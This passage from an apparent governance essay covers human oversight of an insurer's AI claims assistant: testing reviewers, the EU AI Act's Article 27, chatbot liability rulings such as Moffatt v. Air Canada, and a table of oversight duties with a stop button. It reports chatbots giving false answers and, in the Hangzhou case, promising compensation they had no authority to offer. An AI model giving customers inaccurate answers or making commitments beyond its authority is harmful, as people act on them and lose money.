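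It also has to report how many good answers the reviewers stopped, and it should compare the combined results of people and AI with the results of each alone. If the recruiter chooses worse with the ranking program than without it, the insurer has no good reason to use the program, however carefully she reads.

The insurer can also test reviewers' authority. In a drill one Saturday evening, a reviewer could ask to suspend the assistant while someone records how long it takes. The insurer should also check what happened to employees who stopped something outside a drill. If the last one got a poor appraisal for missing her targets, her colleagues may be reluctant to do the same.

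Someone with no stake in the project's success should examine the results, and the insurer should decide beforehand how it will respond if they are bad. The test serves little purpose if reviewers catch only half the errors and the company just sends them on another course.

The AI Act requires far less than this. Article 27 comes closest. It requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before they use it, and to describe their human oversight. It applies to public bodies and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, among others. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has published a draft template for these assessments and will accept comments until 15 January 2027. The duty would be much more meaningful if the template required deployers to report their reviewers' catch rates,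 not just describe their oversight.

Proof of this kind addresses Green's first problem better than his second. A recruiter might be excellent at spotting mistakes in a program that the insurer should never have bought. The board still has to ask what the program is for before asking who will check it.

### Who answers for a chatbot's words?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for a wrong answer from its chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could buy a normal ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada did not grant the reduction after travel, and it refused his application.

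Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal found it remarkable that a company would treat part of its own website as a separate entity responsible for its own actions. It ruled that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot's answers were accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule. Air Canada said the customer should have read it, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The insurer plans to show the current policy paragraph beside each refusal. This will help some customers notice errors, but by the same reasoning the insurer may still have to pay for errors that customers miss.

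The decision does not bind other courts, and later rulings have gone both for and against AI companies. In May 2025 a court in Georgia dismissed a defamation claim against OpenAI by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The court did so partly because OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg provisionally barred xAI from spreading a false statement that Grok had made about the campaign group Campact. In a case that became known in January 2026, a court in Hangzhou rejected a claim against an AI company whose chatbot had promised a user compensation if its answer was wrong. The insurer's situation is much closer to Air Canada's, because none of these three companies was answering a customer's question about its own terms.

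Like Moffatt, the man with the rotten kitchen floor spent money because he believed a chatbot. The insurer might have to pay him under similar reasoning, although national laws differ. The father's policy, by contrast, covered the burst pipe all along. Unless he has missed a deadline, he can claim under it whatever the assistant told his daughter, and he mainly needs somebody to tell him so.

Neither man can expect much help from the EU's new Product Liability Directive. It covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, not for purely financial losses.

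### The insurer's allocation of duties

The rules for companies that develop general-purpose AI models provide a useful way to divide up the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that all this works. These rules do not apply to the insurer, but it can use the same division and add the jobs its assistant requires.

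| Duty | Who has it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Oversee the risk | The board | Figures on serious errors that reached customers, and the power to end the project |
| Own the system | The head of claims, with a deputy | A budget, and a say over staffing and targets |
| Keep the documents current | The manager responsible for the policy terms | A list of every file the assistant uses |
| Review answers and payments | Trained claims staff | Time, the current terms and freedom to object |
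| Support and monitor | The risk department | Access to the logs, and control of the planted errors |
| Stop the system | Any reviewer on duty | A button that works at weekends |
| Provide assurance | Internal audit | Independence from the head of claims |
| Answer to the customer | The insurer, through a named employee | Authority to correct a decision and pay |

The insurer can reduce the risk of letting any reviewer stop the system by limiting the button to one topic at a time. If a reviewer stops the answers about empty homes on a Friday evening for no good reason, only about three of the month's forty customers with such questions will have to wait for an employee on Monday. Without the button, a reviewer who notices wrong answers can't stop the assistant from giving them all weekend. Only the head of claims should be able to restart the topic, after someone has found the cause.

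The software company still has its own duties. It has to provide a clear notice and working logs, and a good contract also requires it to give warning before it changes the model. If the software company causes an error, the insurer can try to recover the money from it, but the customer shouldn't have to wait for the two companies to agree.

The same goes for errors by employees. If Jonas wrongly refused a claim, the insurer should apologise and pay in its own name, then find out whether he had the time and information to get it right.

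The manager responsible for the policy terms answers for the outdated booklet. Under this arrangement, new terms can't take effect until that manager confirms in writing that the assistant is using them.
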